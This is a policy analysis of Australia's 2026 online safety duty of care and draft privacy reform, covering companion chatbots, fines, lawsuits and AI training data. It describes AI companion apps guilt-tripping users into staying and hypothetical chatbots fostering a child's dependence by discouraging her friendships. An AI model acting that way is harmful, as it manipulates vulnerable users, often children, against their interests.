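When the duty replaces the codes, their detailed instructions on age checks for companion chatbots will end. The new law has its own age provisions, and the Senate committee's November report treats "age assurance and access control measures" as a separate part of the bill. Pornography will require an age check, but it is less certain that a companion app with no explicit content will. The Act may settle this, or the answer may depend on what is reasonably practicable for each app and on any rules the minister or the Commissioner makes before the codes end.

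### What is known about harm and benefit

Much of eSafety's early evidence was anecdotal, which showed that the problem existed but not how common it was. In 2025 the regulator warned that some children were talking to chatbots for hours a day, often about sex or self-harm. Inman Grant relayed reports from schools that ten- and eleven-year-olds were spending five or six hours a day with AI companions. In October 2025 the Commissioner ordered four AI companion companies, including Character.AI, to explain how they protect children. UTS (2026) took the view that eSafety's March 2026 report put the onus back on the technology companies.

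In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), the advocacy group Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion. About a third said talking to one was at least as satisfying as talking to friends. In the United Kingdom, the youth charity OnSide found that two in five teenagers had used AI for advice, emotional support or a chat, according to Women's Agenda's *Ban social media but drop 'mandatory guardrails' on AI?*. One in five said a chatbot was "easier than talking to a real person".

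These surveys measure use and opinion at one moment. If lonely teenagers use companions more than others do, the surveys cannot show whether the companions made them lonely or they turned to companions because they were already lonely. A high rate of use also does not establish dependence, since many of the 72% may have tried a companion once out of curiosity.

Two sets of experiments come closer to showing cause, although both used adults. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to an AI companion, talk to a person, watch online videos or do nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the human conversation did, and more than the videos. In another, week-long study, participants felt less lonely after their daily sessions. The random assignment makes this good evidence of a short-term benefit, but the studies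 were too short to show much about the effects of a year of nightly use.

Fang and colleagues, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 adults for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but this is only a correlation because participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum. The randomly assigned conditions had smaller and more mixed effects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent. Every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether chatbots in general make people lonelier.

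The best causal evidence for Chaney's clause may be about product design. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In around two in five cases, the app tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty. In experiments with adults, such replies kept people talking for longer. Talking for longer is not the same as being dependent, but a regulator can look for these replies in a product without having to diagnose any particular child.

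According to UTS, a Florida mother alleged that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot, modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, before his death by suicide. A lawsuit can reveal what a company knew and what its product wrote, but an allegation does not establish what caused a death. In an article on Kate Chaney's website, Jeannie Paterson, who co-directs the University of Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics, suggests that companions might make things worse because they tend to agree with users and encourage them, so that troubling ideas intensify. A young user in the same article knows that a chatbot "isn't a human" but still thinks it can understand someone deeply. Reminding children that they are talking to a machine may therefore achieve less than legislators hope.

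There is reason to worry about heavy use and to think that some use helps, but none of these experiments measures long-term dependence in children. Parliament acted without that evidence, which is defensible when the possible harm is severe, but the Commissioner has no research finding on how much use is too much.

### Three invented cases

A 13-year-old might use an AI maths tutor four evenings a week. It greets him by name, praises his effort and tells him it is proud of him. This is almost certainly outside the clause, because a friendly teacher's manner is not emotional intimacy in the ordinary sense, and he relies on the tutor only for help with algebra. It would be different if the company tried to increase use by having the tutor message him on Saturdays to say that it missed him and that his classmates didn't understand him as it did.

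**A romantic role-play app.** A 15-year-old talks every day to a character who calls her his girlfriend, sulks when she mentions a party and begs her not to log off. This is the clearest case, because the character simulates intimacy and his jealousy encourages her to choose him over her friends. The company may argue that its terms limit the app to adults and that she lied about her age. That argument is weak if the company only asked her to tick a box, since the duty takes account of what a company ought to know and the measures available to it. If the character wrote nothing explicit, the codes might not apply, and Chaney's clause would matter most.

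A lonely 14-year-old girl who has just changed schools uses a general-purpose assistant every night, at first for homework and then to talk about her day. It remembers the names of the girls who ignore her and replies with sympathy. After three months she talks to hardly anyone else.

If the assistant tells her that it will always be there and that she doesn't need those girls, the clause probably applies. If it comforts her, helps her plan a conversation with a classmate and suggests the school counsellor, the company has a good argument that the assistant fosters human relationships. Most likely, the assistant will do something in between. It will be kind, answer whatever she writes and never bring up other people. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether that "fosters" dependence.

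The company also has to find her among its other users. Suppose it has 100,000 Australian users under 18, of whom 1,000 have become dependent in the way the clause describes. A detector that catches 80% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 800 dependent children and 4,950 others, or about six false alarms for every correct one.

With those numbers, a mild response makes sense. The assistant could suggest a break or ask the child whether there is someone she trusts, which would do the 4,950 very little harm. Locking accounts or alerting parents would be much harder to justify, particularly for a child whose trouble is at home. A better detector would make stronger responses easier to justify, but it would probably have to read more of what children write in private, and the duty requires a company to weigh the effect on privacy, among other things.

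### Objections to the clause, and the replies

Johnson and Ambrose's complaint about the bill's broad definitions applies fairly strongly here. Bot Mutiny points out that the Guardian's account does not explain how to judge whether a platform had simulated intimacy or fostered dependence. A cautious company might respond by making its chatbot cold towards every teenager, which would be bad for the girl in the third case.

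One reply is that the clause applies only when several conditions are all met. The Commissioner can also publish guidelines with examples, as the September draft allowed. On the day the Australian House voted, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that instead bars chatbot operators from offering minors twelve listed categories of unsafe features. A list makes it clearer what a company must remove. But it also goes out of date, and a company can redesign a feature to avoid the description, which is the weakness that led Australia towards a general duty.

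Age checks raise a different problem, because a company cannot identify the children among its users without also learning something about the adults. People tell chatbots things they would tell few others, so a leak of records linking those conversations to identity documents would seriously harm them. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that many US chatbot bills copy ineffective methods from social media regulation, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

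Chaney's clause, as quoted, does not mention age checks. A company could avoid checking ages by treating every user as a child until it has reason to think otherwise. New York's law works in a similar way, since its limits also protect users whose age the operator has not checked. This seems reasonable for a homework tutor or a general assistant, because few adults would object to losing the guilt-tripping. It doesn't work for a romantic companion app, where simulated intimacy is the whole product. In practice, such an app will have to check ages or give up the romance, and the privacy objection remains.

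The most serious objection is that children may lose help they value. Pursuit's *We built AI friends but forgot the safeguards*, a University of Melbourne article, favours clear standards but acknowledges that many young people turn to bots because human help feels out of reach. Gannon (2026), who heads the child protection group ICMEC Australia, also calls for regulation in *Innovation without ethics*, but says companions may have legitimate uses, including therapy for people who are lonely or isolated. The experiments on loneliness support Gannon's point, at least for adults and over short periods.

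As written, the clause allows this kind of help. A chatbot may listen to a distressed child at midnight, provided that it does not set itself up as a substitute for people. The greater risk is that companies will exclude under-18s altogether, because that is cheaper than building a chatbot that is supportive without becoming a substitute. One of the most popular companion chatbot companies had already barred them before the bill existed. Pursuit welcomed that ban as a start and called for stronger mental health services alongside it. The clause does not provide those services, so a child who loses a chatbot because of it may have nobody else to talk to.

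## How will the duty of care be enforced, and what are the objections to it?

The eSafety Commissioner will enforce the duty of care, and people who suffer harm will also be able to sue. When the government introduced the bill in October 2026, it planned for only the Commissioner to enforce the duty. It later added the right to sue and raised the maximum fine to win the Greens' votes in the Senate.

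### From the October bill to the November vote

Before the bill reached Parliament, the government softened the September draft by dropping the minister's power to add new harms and excluding news and research. The House passed the bill on 28 October with 23 amendments, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026). One amendment was the clause on chatbots that foster dependence in children.

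The Coalition, the opposition alliance of the Liberal and National parties, rejected the bill and called for a crackdown on harmful content under existing laws. The government therefore needed the support of the Greens, who hold the balance of power in the Senate. The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026) reports that the government took small businesses and religious organisations out of the bill after a Senate committee suggested changes on Friday 20 November. The religious exemption may be narrower than this suggests, because the committee's report discusses religious *material* as a kind of excluded content, which might protect a sermon but not everything on a church's website.

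The Greens announced their agreement with the government on 24 November. According to The Point's *Big Tech faces billion-dollar fines and lawsuits under sweeping safety reforms* (2026), they obtained a private right to sue, fines of up to 5% of global revenue, rules requiring companies to prevent harm from addictive design, and provisions for an independent ombudsman. Both houses passed the bill the next day. The committee had reported before the deal, so it could not examine the final wording of the right to sue or the new penalty, which are probably the two provisions that worry companies most.

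ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reported that the bill "became law" in the House. It still needed Royal Assent, so Smalley's phrase, "pending law", is more accurate. Press reports of the vote give no date for assent. Stan's report that the duty "takes effect in a year" suggests that the bill kept the September draft's twelve-month delay after assent. If the bill receives assent before the end of December 2026, the duty would start between late November and the end of December 2027.

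The duty may not last long. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, told Parliament that he would repeal the law if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election. If that election comes in the first half of the year, as the usual three-year cycle suggests, the duty will have applied for only about six months. A company that delays spending on compliance in the hope of a repeal would risk large fines.

### Investigations, warnings and directions

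The Commissioner enforces the Online Safety Act in steps of increasing severity, the lowest of which is asking for information. The new law considerably strengthens this step. The Office of Impact Analysis lists better powers to monitor services and gather evidence, audits of certain services, and transparency reports from high-risk ones. The Senate committee's report also describes "sock puppet identities", which are false accounts that an investigator might use to see what a service shows to someone who appears to be 14.

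If the Commissioner concludes that a company has broken a rule, a formal warning may be enough. A warning carries no fine, but the company can hardly argue later that it did not know about a risk the Commissioner described in writing. A remedial direction goes further and orders the company to take particular steps, such as fixing a faulty age check by a certain date. The most severe option is a civil penalty, for which the Commissioner has to go to court.

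Suppose a companion app is giving teenagers advice on extreme dieting. The Commissioner asks for the app's risk assessment and finds that the company wrote it 16 months ago, before it replaced the underlying model. The company has missed its annual assessment, and the Commissioner can establish that breach without arguing about dieting, design or what was practicable. The Commissioner could then direct the company to assess the new model and fix any problems it finds. If the company refuses, the court would have to decide whether it obeyed a clear order.

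Most early cases will probably look like this one, because it is easier to prove that an assessment is missing than that a company did too little to make its service safe. The second requires experts, internal documents and a judgment about cost.

### How large can the fines be?

The Australian Government's September draft sets the maximum penalty for an individual at 60,000 penalty units. Under the general rule for federal civil penalties, a court can fine a company up to five times that amount, or 300,000 units. The reported maximum of A$109.2 million therefore implies a unit worth A$364. This is plausible, since the unit was worth A$330 before its scheduled inflation adjustment in July 2026. At A$330, the maximum for a company would have been A$99 million. An individual who runs a service alone could be fined up to A$21.84 million at the implied rate.

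Reports of the final law differ on whether the new percentage replaces this sum. ABC News and The Queenslander suggest that it does, describing an increase from A$109 million to 5% of global revenue. Stan and Information Age give both figures, joined by "or". The difference matters much more to smaller companies than to Meta. If the percentage had replaced the fixed sum, a company with a turnover of A$100 million would face at most A$5 million, less than a twentieth of the original maximum. The Greens are unlikely to have negotiated a cut for such companies. Australian consumer law already sets its maximum penalty at the greatest of several sums, and the duty of care probably works the same way.

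On that reading, the percentage takes over at a turnover of A$2.184 billion, because 5% of that figure is A$109.2 million.

| Global turnover | 5% of turnover | Maximum fine, if the greater sum applies |
|---|---|---|
| A$100 million | A$5 million | A$109.2 million |
| A$1 billion | A$50 million | A$109.2 million |
| A$2.184 billion | A$109.2 million | A$109.2 million |
| A$10 billion | A$500 million | A$500 million |
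| A$200 billion | A$10 billion | A$10 billion |

The Queenslander put Meta's possible fine at about A$10 billion, which corresponds to the last row. Meta's 2025 revenue was about US$200 billion, so the figure may be in US dollars. If so, the fine would be closer to A$15 billion at the exchange rate in ABC News' report.

These sums assume that the law counts the revenue of the whole corporate group. Many global companies operate in Australia through a local subsidiary. If the court considered only the subsidiary, one with revenue of A$1 billion would face a maximum penalty of A$109.2 million, even if its parent earned A$200 billion. The reports all refer to "global revenue", which suggests that the group's revenue would count, but the maximum will depend on how the Act defines turnover and which year it measures.

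Communications Minister Anika Wells defended the 5% maximum fine as falling between Canada's 3% and the European Union's 6%. The United Kingdom, whose law is probably the closest model, allows 10%. Wells also said European courts tend to impose only part of the maximum. Australian courts also usually reserve the maximum for the worst cases, so a first fine of A$10 billion is very unlikely.

### Notices against apps that make fake nudes

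The Commissioner's new notices, which order app stores and search engines to remove fake-nude apps or links to them, are a faster tool than the duty of care. The Commissioner only has to check whether the app or link has been removed, not assess what was practicable or how much it would have cost.

The large app stores have offices in Australia and much to lose, so they are likely to comply with a notice even when an app's maker is overseas. But the maker can upload the app again under a new name, and the Commissioner would then have to issue another notice.

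General-purpose image generators mostly fall outside this power. If 2% of a million pictures made with a generator are fake nudes, that is 20,000 abusive images, but the tool is still not *predominantly* for making them. The Commissioner would have to rely on the duty of care, which requires the company to act against the harm its service causes. Removing an app also doesn't remove pictures that are already circulating, so victims still need the Commissioner's older powers to have them taken down.

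The September draft delays the duty by twelve months. The notices do not depend on the duty, so they could start sooner.

### Who can sue, and for what?

Before the Greens' deal, the bill did not provide for compensation. The Commissioner could seek a fine, but fines go to the government. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, said in a university media release quoted by So that the original framework was meant to prevent harm and "did not provide a dedicated right" to compensation for people already harmed.

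Individuals and groups will now be able to sue a platform that breaches its duty, according to Stan. The legal journalist Matthew Taylor links the right to "recognised psychological harm" from addictive features or harmful content. Similarly, Australian negligence law generally requires a person claiming for purely mental harm to show a recognised psychiatric illness rather than ordinary distress. If the Act follows that approach, a teenager who develops an eating disorder might have a claim, but one who was humiliated and miserable for a month might not. These cases will most likely go to the Federal Court, because it already hears the Commissioner's penalty cases and many of the country's class actions.

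To win a case, a claimant has to prove that the company breached its duty and that the breach caused the harm. Suppose the company behind an AI image generator could have checked uploaded photographs at little expense but didn't, and a user turned a woman's photograph into a fake nude that left her with a diagnosed illness. Her case is fairly strong, because the check would have stopped that picture. If the company already had the check and the user found a way around it, she may lose, even though her illness is just as serious.

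Claims about addictive design will be harder to prove. A young man with depression may have scrolled for five hours a night, but he may also have lost a job and slept badly for years, and his depression may have caused the scrolling. A court would have to separate these causes with limited research to guide it. Internal company documents may help, because the duty requires companies to write down the risks they foresee, and a claimant can ask a court to order the documents' disclosure.

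Johnson and Ambrose urged the committee not to create a private right to sue, arguing that it leads to frivolous lawsuits. Australia has some protection against these because the losing side in a civil case usually has to pay much of the winner's legal costs. The same rule discourages people with good claims, who could lose their homes if they sue Google and fail. Group claims spread that risk, and funders sometimes take it on in return for a share of any payout. The external complaints body in the Greens' deal may be more useful to most people than a right to sue. Stan describes it as a faster route alongside the courts, though its usefulness would depend on its power to order remedies.

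Supporters of the right to sue can cite lawsuits in the United States. Information Age reports that Meta agreed to pay US$18 billion, more than 5% of its annual revenue, to settle action by several states over features designed to keep young people engaged. In March 2026 a California jury found against Meta and YouTube over the design of their platforms. These cases show that lawsuits can hurt very large companies, but individual Australians are unlikely to receive as much, because the settlement was with state governments and US juries can award sums that Australian judges would not.

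### Will companies remove lawful speech?

The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, a response to the September draft, argues that a company with legal duties over broadly defined harms will remove borderline material rather than risk a penalty.

This is a strong argument, because a company that leaves a harmful post online risks a large fine and a lawsuit, while one that deletes a lawful post will usually face nothing worse than an annoyed user. The government's communications department told the Office of Impact Analysis that services might moderate content more strictly than intended, and proposed to address this through guidance. Guidance can reassure companies about clear cases, but the argument is about borderline ones.

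The exclusions for journalism, research and health information are a better answer. They free a company from having to suppress such material, so it can cite them if the Commissioner asks why a graphic news report is still online. But they don't oblige the company to keep the report up, so a journalist whose article is removed would need some other right to have it restored. The bill's complaint procedures might provide one if they cover wrongful removal.

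The Coalition was also right to object to the minister's power in the September draft. Wells said in a television interview that the test for a new serious harm "would ultimately be made by me", which gave opponents their strongest argument. Angus Taylor called the draft "a blank cheque for political censorship". He used almost the same words about the final bill on 25 November, but they fit it much less well because the government had removed the power.

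The list of harms to children still has an open category, so the Commissioner will have some discretion over how broadly to read it, at least until a court rules on the question.

The Liberal Party also objected that the draft's reference to material that promotes "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality" could cover ordinary political or religious debate. The government tightened the definition before the final vote. Wells said the definition was aimed at material that pushes violence and harassment at children, not at opinions about feminism. It appears only in the list of harms to children, but a platform that does not know its users' ages may remove the material for adults as well.

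US objections overlap with the Coalition's. Ambassador David Brat said that vague harms backed by a 5% penalty would push platforms to censor, and that the burden would fall disproportionately on American companies. The burden will fall mostly on American companies, largely because they run the biggest services Australians use. In September the US embassy had also warned against "forced chronological feeds". For adults, the final law requires less than that. Platforms must offer an easy-to-find switch that turns off the algorithmic feed. Albanese replied to the speech objection in October by telling Parliament that Australians could now "decide themselves" what they see, instead of leaving it to someone in the United States. The switch does give users that choice, but it doesn't address the concern that platforms will delete posts, since users can't choose to see posts that have been removed.

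### Encryption and private messages

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. Johnson and Ambrose worry that the duty might push companies to weaken this encryption or withhold it from teenagers, even if the law doesn't explicitly require either. A messaging company that has to protect children from grooming but cannot read its users' messages might decide it is legally safest to stop encrypting them. Criminals could move to another app, and everyone else would lose some security.

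The government replies that a company has to weigh privacy when it decides what to do. Wells also said the final law includes stronger privacy protections. A company could argue that it can act on reports from users, limit contact from strangers and look for suspicious patterns of behaviour without reading messages. These measures would catch fewer offenders than scanning every message, so the dispute is about how much protection against grooming the law should give up to keep communication private.

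An explicit rule on encryption would settle this better than a weighing exercise. Under the Commissioner's 2024 standard for messaging services, a company does not have to build a systemic weakness into its encryption. The duty of care will replace that standard. If the Act contains no equivalent rule, companies will have only one factor among several in place of a clear protection.

### Small businesses and the official cost estimate

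The Liberal Party complained that the government had not considered the effect on small businesses. Wells later said that the law would not cover low-risk small businesses, and gave a café's or a bookkeeper's website as examples. The "low-risk" condition is important because an exemption based on size alone would also cover a nudify app run by three people.

The communications department estimates that the changes will cost Australian businesses an average of A$1.408 million a year over ten years, or about A$14 million in total. According to the Office of Impact Analysis, the estimate covers the labour and legal costs of studying the law and working out what to do, as well as the cost of developing internal compliance systems and replying to requests for transparency reports.

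This is a small number. Spread over 1,000 businesses, it comes to A$1,408 each a year, which would buy a few hours of a lawyer's time. Spread over 10,000, it is A$141. A single AI company that tests every new model for harm to children could easily spend more than the national total. The estimate makes sense only if very few Australian businesses will have to do much and most of the cost will fall on foreign companies, whose costs it appears to exclude.

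The estimate also leaves out effects that are hard to price, such as the removal of lawful posts or the closure of small forums whose owners are nervous. The department announced it with the September draft, before the Greens' deal, so it cannot include the cost of defending private lawsuits. The Office of Impact Analysis checked whether the supporting documents were relevant and covered the required questions, but it does not assess their quality. These gaps don't make the law a bad bargain, because the official figure also puts no dollar value on the harm the law may prevent. Preventing even a few serious injuries a year could be worth more than A$1.4 million.

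### Those who wanted a stronger law

The Greens and the Australia Institute, a left-leaning think tank that runs The Point, thought the original fines were too small to change the behaviour of the largest companies. They had a case, since A$109.2 million is about five hours' revenue for a company that takes in A$200 billion a year. The institute says more than 80 civil society groups and unions backed its campaign for a right to sue.

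It also found that 93% of Australians agreed that platforms should have to prevent illegal and harmful content. The general idea is popular, but few people would oppose preventing harm. The question did not cover whether they would accept more deleted posts or more age checks in return.

The November deal gave these critics most of what they had asked for on penalties and compensation, but did less about the scope of the duty. Risks to elections and media freedom, which the University of Technology Sydney had found missing from the draft, do not appear in any account of the deal.

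### Have similar duties worked in the UK and the EU?

The EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act both require platforms to assess and reduce risks. The rules took effect in stages, starting with the largest platforms in the EU in August 2023 and with illegal content in the UK in March 2025. The evidence is therefore recent, and most of it concerns what companies did rather than whether people were safer.

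One EU case is encouraging for Australia because a duty to assess risks before launch led TikTok to withdraw a potentially addictive feature in about four months, without a fine. In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over a version of its app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok had launched it in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. The company suspended the rewards within days and agreed in August to withdraw them permanently from the EU.

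The Commission's first fine under the Act took much longer. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to data. These were breaches of fairly specific rules. It is harder to prove that a platform has done too little about harmful content, and Australia's duty depends heavily on that broader judgement.

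The UK has also found it difficult to enforce such a law overseas. In October 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the US message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to hand over its risk assessment and information about its revenue. 4chan had already challenged Ofcom in a US court. Australia's penalties will work best against companies with staff, assets or advertisers in the country. If a website has none of these and its operator refuses to comply, the Commissioner may have to rely on search engines and app stores.

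Users also find ways around the rules. When the UK began requiring age checks for pornography in July 2025, demand rose sharply for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country. Australia has had a similar experience with its social media age limit. The Liberal Party cites an eSafety finding that the share of under-16s using social media had fallen by just 4.4 percentage points three months after the limit began. Three months is a short time, though, and an age limit is easier to evade than a change to the product itself, because a child can lie about their age but can't restore an endless feed that the company has removed for everyone.

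## How would the privacy reform change what AI companies may do with personal data?

The draft privacy bill would replace several detailed rules on personal information with one broad requirement that organisations handle it in a "fair and reasonable" way. AI companies would need clearer consent before inferring sensitive facts about people or selling data about them, but they might find it easier to train models on what people have posted publicly.

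The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026) is an exposure draft that leaves its start dates blank. In its September summary, *A new era for privacy in Australia*, the law firm Sparke Helmore expected the government to introduce the bill in the November sittings and the new rules to start in 2027. The government appears not to have introduced it by 6 December 2026, so the bill was probably still a draft on that date.

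### The law as it stands

The Privacy Act covers most federal agencies and most businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million. Smaller businesses are exempt unless they do certain things, such as providing a health service or trading in personal information. Covered organisations must follow the Australian Privacy Principles, 13 rules on how to collect, use, protect and correct personal information.

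Under those principles, a company may collect only the personal information it reasonably needs for its work. It must collect this lawfully and fairly, and normally from the person concerned. It must take reasonable steps to tell people what it is collecting and why. To use the information for a different purpose, it generally needs their consent, unless the new purpose is related to the old one and people would reasonably expect it.

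The rules are stricter for "sensitive information", which includes health, race, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and some biometric data. A company generally needs a person's consent to collect it. People often give this consent by ticking a box beside terms that few of them read.

Parliament amended the Act on 29 November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024 passes both Houses of Parliament*. The amendments gave the regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, stronger enforcement powers. They also required a children's online privacy code and introduced the duty to disclose automated decisions, which starts on 10 December 2026.

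The right to sue for a serious invasion of privacy also dates from 2024 and took effect in June 2025. Some commentary lists it among the 2026 proposals, but Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia's Privacy Act reforms* correctly places it in the first tranche. A claimant must show that someone intruded on their seclusion or misused information about them, that they had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and that the invasion was serious and either intentional or reckless. The public interest in their privacy must also outweigh any competing public interest.

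The 2026 draft adds no right to sue over an ordinary breach of the privacy principles. If an AI company carelessly mishandles someone's data without seriously invading their privacy, that person would still have to complain to the regulator. The duty of care, by contrast, lets people sue a platform for breaching the duty itself.

Much of the reform predates today's chatbots. Johnson Winter Slattery's *Second tranche of Australian Privacy Act reform* traces it to the competition regulator's inquiry into digital platforms, which ran from 2017 to 2019. Rowland has since cited generative AI as a reason the present Act is "not fit for the digital age", according to Pinsent Masons' *Australia's next set of Privacy Act reforms will address innovation and protection*. The draft bill does not mention AI, so its effect on AI companies depends on how its general wording applies to them.

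### The fair and reasonable test

Under the draft, a regulated organisation may collect, use or disclose personal information only if doing so is lawful and "fair and reasonable in the circumstances". The organisation must consider seven factors. The table draws on the explanations in the Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper.

| Factor | What helps the organisation | What counts against it |
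|---|---|---|
| Reasonable expectations | A reasonable person in the individual's position would expect the practice | People would learn of it only from a privacy policy |
| Link to the organisation's work | A clear connection with what it does | No clear connection |
| Transparency | A plain explanation at the right time | A long or vague policy |
| Data minimisation | It handles no more than the purpose requires | Less data, or data that identifies nobody, would do |
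| Genuine choice | An easy setting or opt-out | Take-it-or-leave-it terms or a manipulative design |
| Impact and proportionality | Low risk, or benefits that justify the risk | Significant risk to people, mostly for the organisation's benefit |
| A child's best interests | The practice serves the child | It sacrifices the child's interests to the company's |

An organisation does not have to satisfy every factor, and no single factor is decisive. The child's best interests carry extra weight because they are "a primary consideration", but the department notes that an organisation may balance them against the interests of parents, other children and businesses.

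The test does not apply where another law requires or authorises the handling of the information, or in listed situations such as a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. A chatbot company that reads a conversation because a user seems about to attempt suicide could probably rely on the exception for serious threats.

Like the duty of care, this is a general standard, but it would replace some fairly clear rules. A company would no longer be expressly required to get consent before using data for an unrelated purpose, or to collect data from the person concerned where practicable. Both would instead be weighed in deciding whether a practice is fair. The regulator can sometimes point to missing consent today, but under the reform it would have to argue that the practice is unfair on balance.

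### Wider definitions and stricter consent

The Act currently protects information "about" an identifiable person. The draft would change this to information that "relates to" an identifiable person. Under a note in the draft, a person can be identifiable without being named if the data lets someone single them out. If someone used a chatbot under a false name and spent a year asking about one town, one job and one illness, their account data would very likely be covered.

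Context can also bring information within the definition. In the department's example, a building inspector's findings about storm damage relate to the property. If a regulator later uses them to decide whether the inspector was negligent, they also relate to the inspector.

The draft clarifies that a company "collects" information when it generates or derives it. The department confirms that this includes inferences drawn by AI. The existing rule that personal information need not be true would still apply, so a company could not escape the Act by showing that its model's inference was wrong.

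Consent would have to be voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous. A pre-ticked box would probably not qualify, nor would a single click covering ten different uses. In her release, Rowland promised choices without "take-it-or-leave-it conditions", but the consultation paper would sometimes allow a company to require consent as a condition of using a particular feature. Consent could still be implied by a person's actions if its purpose is obvious.

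The draft would make precise location records sensitive information. It covers data that places someone within a 500-metre radius and tracks them over time. A single location shared to find a nearby café would not count, but a month-long log of an AI assistant user's movements around the city would.

### Selling data, and handling it for someone else

The draft would ban an organisation from trading personal information without consent. "Trade" means disclosing it for money or something else of value, or for direct marketing. The ban has exceptions for the sale of a whole business, for fraud prevention, and for disclosures needed to supply something the person asked for.

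The trading rule could favour scraping over licensing as a way to get AI training data. Suppose a forum sells its archive of public posts to an AI company for A$5 million. Because the forum is being paid for personal information, it would apparently need consent from the people who wrote the posts. If the AI company instead copies the same posts from the public website without paying, the trading rule does not apply. The forum might argue that it cannot "make accessible" what anyone can already read, but if that argument fails, scraping would be easier than licensing. That seems undesirable, because a licence at least records where the data came from and who is responsible for it.

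The draft would also distinguish a controller, which decides why to handle the data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's written instructions. Suppose a bank uses an AI company's chatbot to answer customers. While the AI company follows the bank's instructions, it would be directly responsible only for keeping the data secure and managing its own privacy practices openly, and the bank would be responsible for the rest.

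The AI company would lose this protection if it used the customers' conversations to improve its own model, because that purpose is its own and not the bank's. The split applies only if the Act covers both parties. A hairdresser with a turnover of A$400,000 is usually exempt, so an AI company that runs the salon's booking assistant could not be its processor and would owe all the duties itself. This could burden AI companies with thousands of small customers.

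### Training a model on public posts

Suppose a developer copies 50 million public posts by Australians to train a language model. In one, a woman writes under her own name about living with bipolar disorder.

Under *present law*, her post is health information, and the rule requiring consent has no general exception for public material. In 2021 the privacy regulator found that Clearview AI had broken the law by collecting images of Australians' faces from the web without consent. In October 2024 it warned AI developers not to assume that they may use data just because they can access it. On a strict reading, the developer therefore needs the woman's consent, but it has no practical way to get consent from everyone in her position. The law has done little to stop such training, however. Meta told a Senate committee in September 2024 that it had trained AI on Australian adults' public posts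 without offering them the opt-out it gave Europeans.

The draft would drop the consent requirement for sensitive information collected from a "publicly available document". The department gives social media posts as a possible example. A post can qualify even if readers have to pay or open an account to see it, as long as any ordinary member of the public could do so. A post visible only to chosen friends would not qualify.

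The developer would still have to pass the fair and reasonable test. Training is clearly connected with its work, and most individual posts pose little risk. But someone who wrote for a support forum in 2012 would hardly have expected their posts to train an AI model, and the developer probably never told them. The developer could improve its case by removing names, leaving out health forums, accepting objections and testing whether the model reproduces training data about private individuals. A developer that did all this would have a good chance of complying, unlike one that copied everything without telling anyone.

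For sensitive posts, the draft allows more than the current Act does. It replaces a rule that developers can hardly follow with a standard that careful developers can meet. People may reasonably prefer this change, but it does not fit Rowland's description of the reform as simply strengthening privacy.

The exception's limits are also unclear. Clearview copied photographs and used them to make biometric templates, which are numerical descriptions of faces that allow a computer to recognise them. A company could argue that it had collected a template "from" a public photograph and so needed no consent. The better reading is probably that the company generated the template rather than collected it, but the text is ambiguous.

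The new rules would apply to any use of personal information after they start, even if it was acquired years earlier, so a developer that retrained a model on posts it copied in 2023 would have to pass the test. The draft exempts human research from the privacy principles if it has ethics approval and follows guidelines from the regulator. A university that trains a diagnostic model on patient records might qualify, but a company building a general chatbot would find it hard to present all of its training as approved human research.

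### Inferring an illness from chat logs

A man asks a chatbot why he is always thirsty, what metformin does and which shoes are best for numb feet. He never writes that he has diabetes, but the company's software labels him "probably diabetic" and uses the label to choose advertisements.

*Present law* probably already requires consent for this, because the label is health information and the company has put it in a record. The company might reply that it collected only his questions, which he chose to type, and analysed them afterwards.

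The draft would remove most of that argument. If the company gathers the messages partly to infer illnesses, it would collect health information when he types them. If it decides to infer illnesses only later, it would collect the information when it first records or uses the inference. The department's example is a company that takes an order for a halal meal and later uses it to infer the customer's religion for marketing. Merely holding messages that could reveal an illness would not count as collecting health information.

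The company would therefore need consent before making or using the label, and a general agreement to "personalised services" would probably not be specific enough. It could not rely on the new exception for information strictly necessary to provide what someone has requested, because the draft excludes direct marketing from it.

The exception could help if the man asked for a meal plan suited to his symptoms. The consultation paper describes a further safeguard under which a company could use information collected this way only to provide the requested service, but the exception's wording doesn't include this limit. If the government wants the limit, it should add it to the wording. Otherwise, a company could collect the information for a meal plan and then argue that reusing it to train a model was fair and reasonable.

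For a child, the exception would apply only if the service is necessary to protect the child from harm or support the child's wellbeing. A counselling service could rely on the exception for a 14-year-old, but a companion app that offers entertainment probably could not, so it would need valid consent to collect what the child reveals about their health.

The draft would strengthen protection more clearly for this use than for the other two. It would matter less for training on ordinary chat logs. Today a company generally needs consent to reuse health information, unless the new purpose is directly related to the original one and people would expect it. Under the draft, the consent rule covers only *collecting* sensitive information, so a later use would depend on the general test.

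### Recording bystanders with smart glasses

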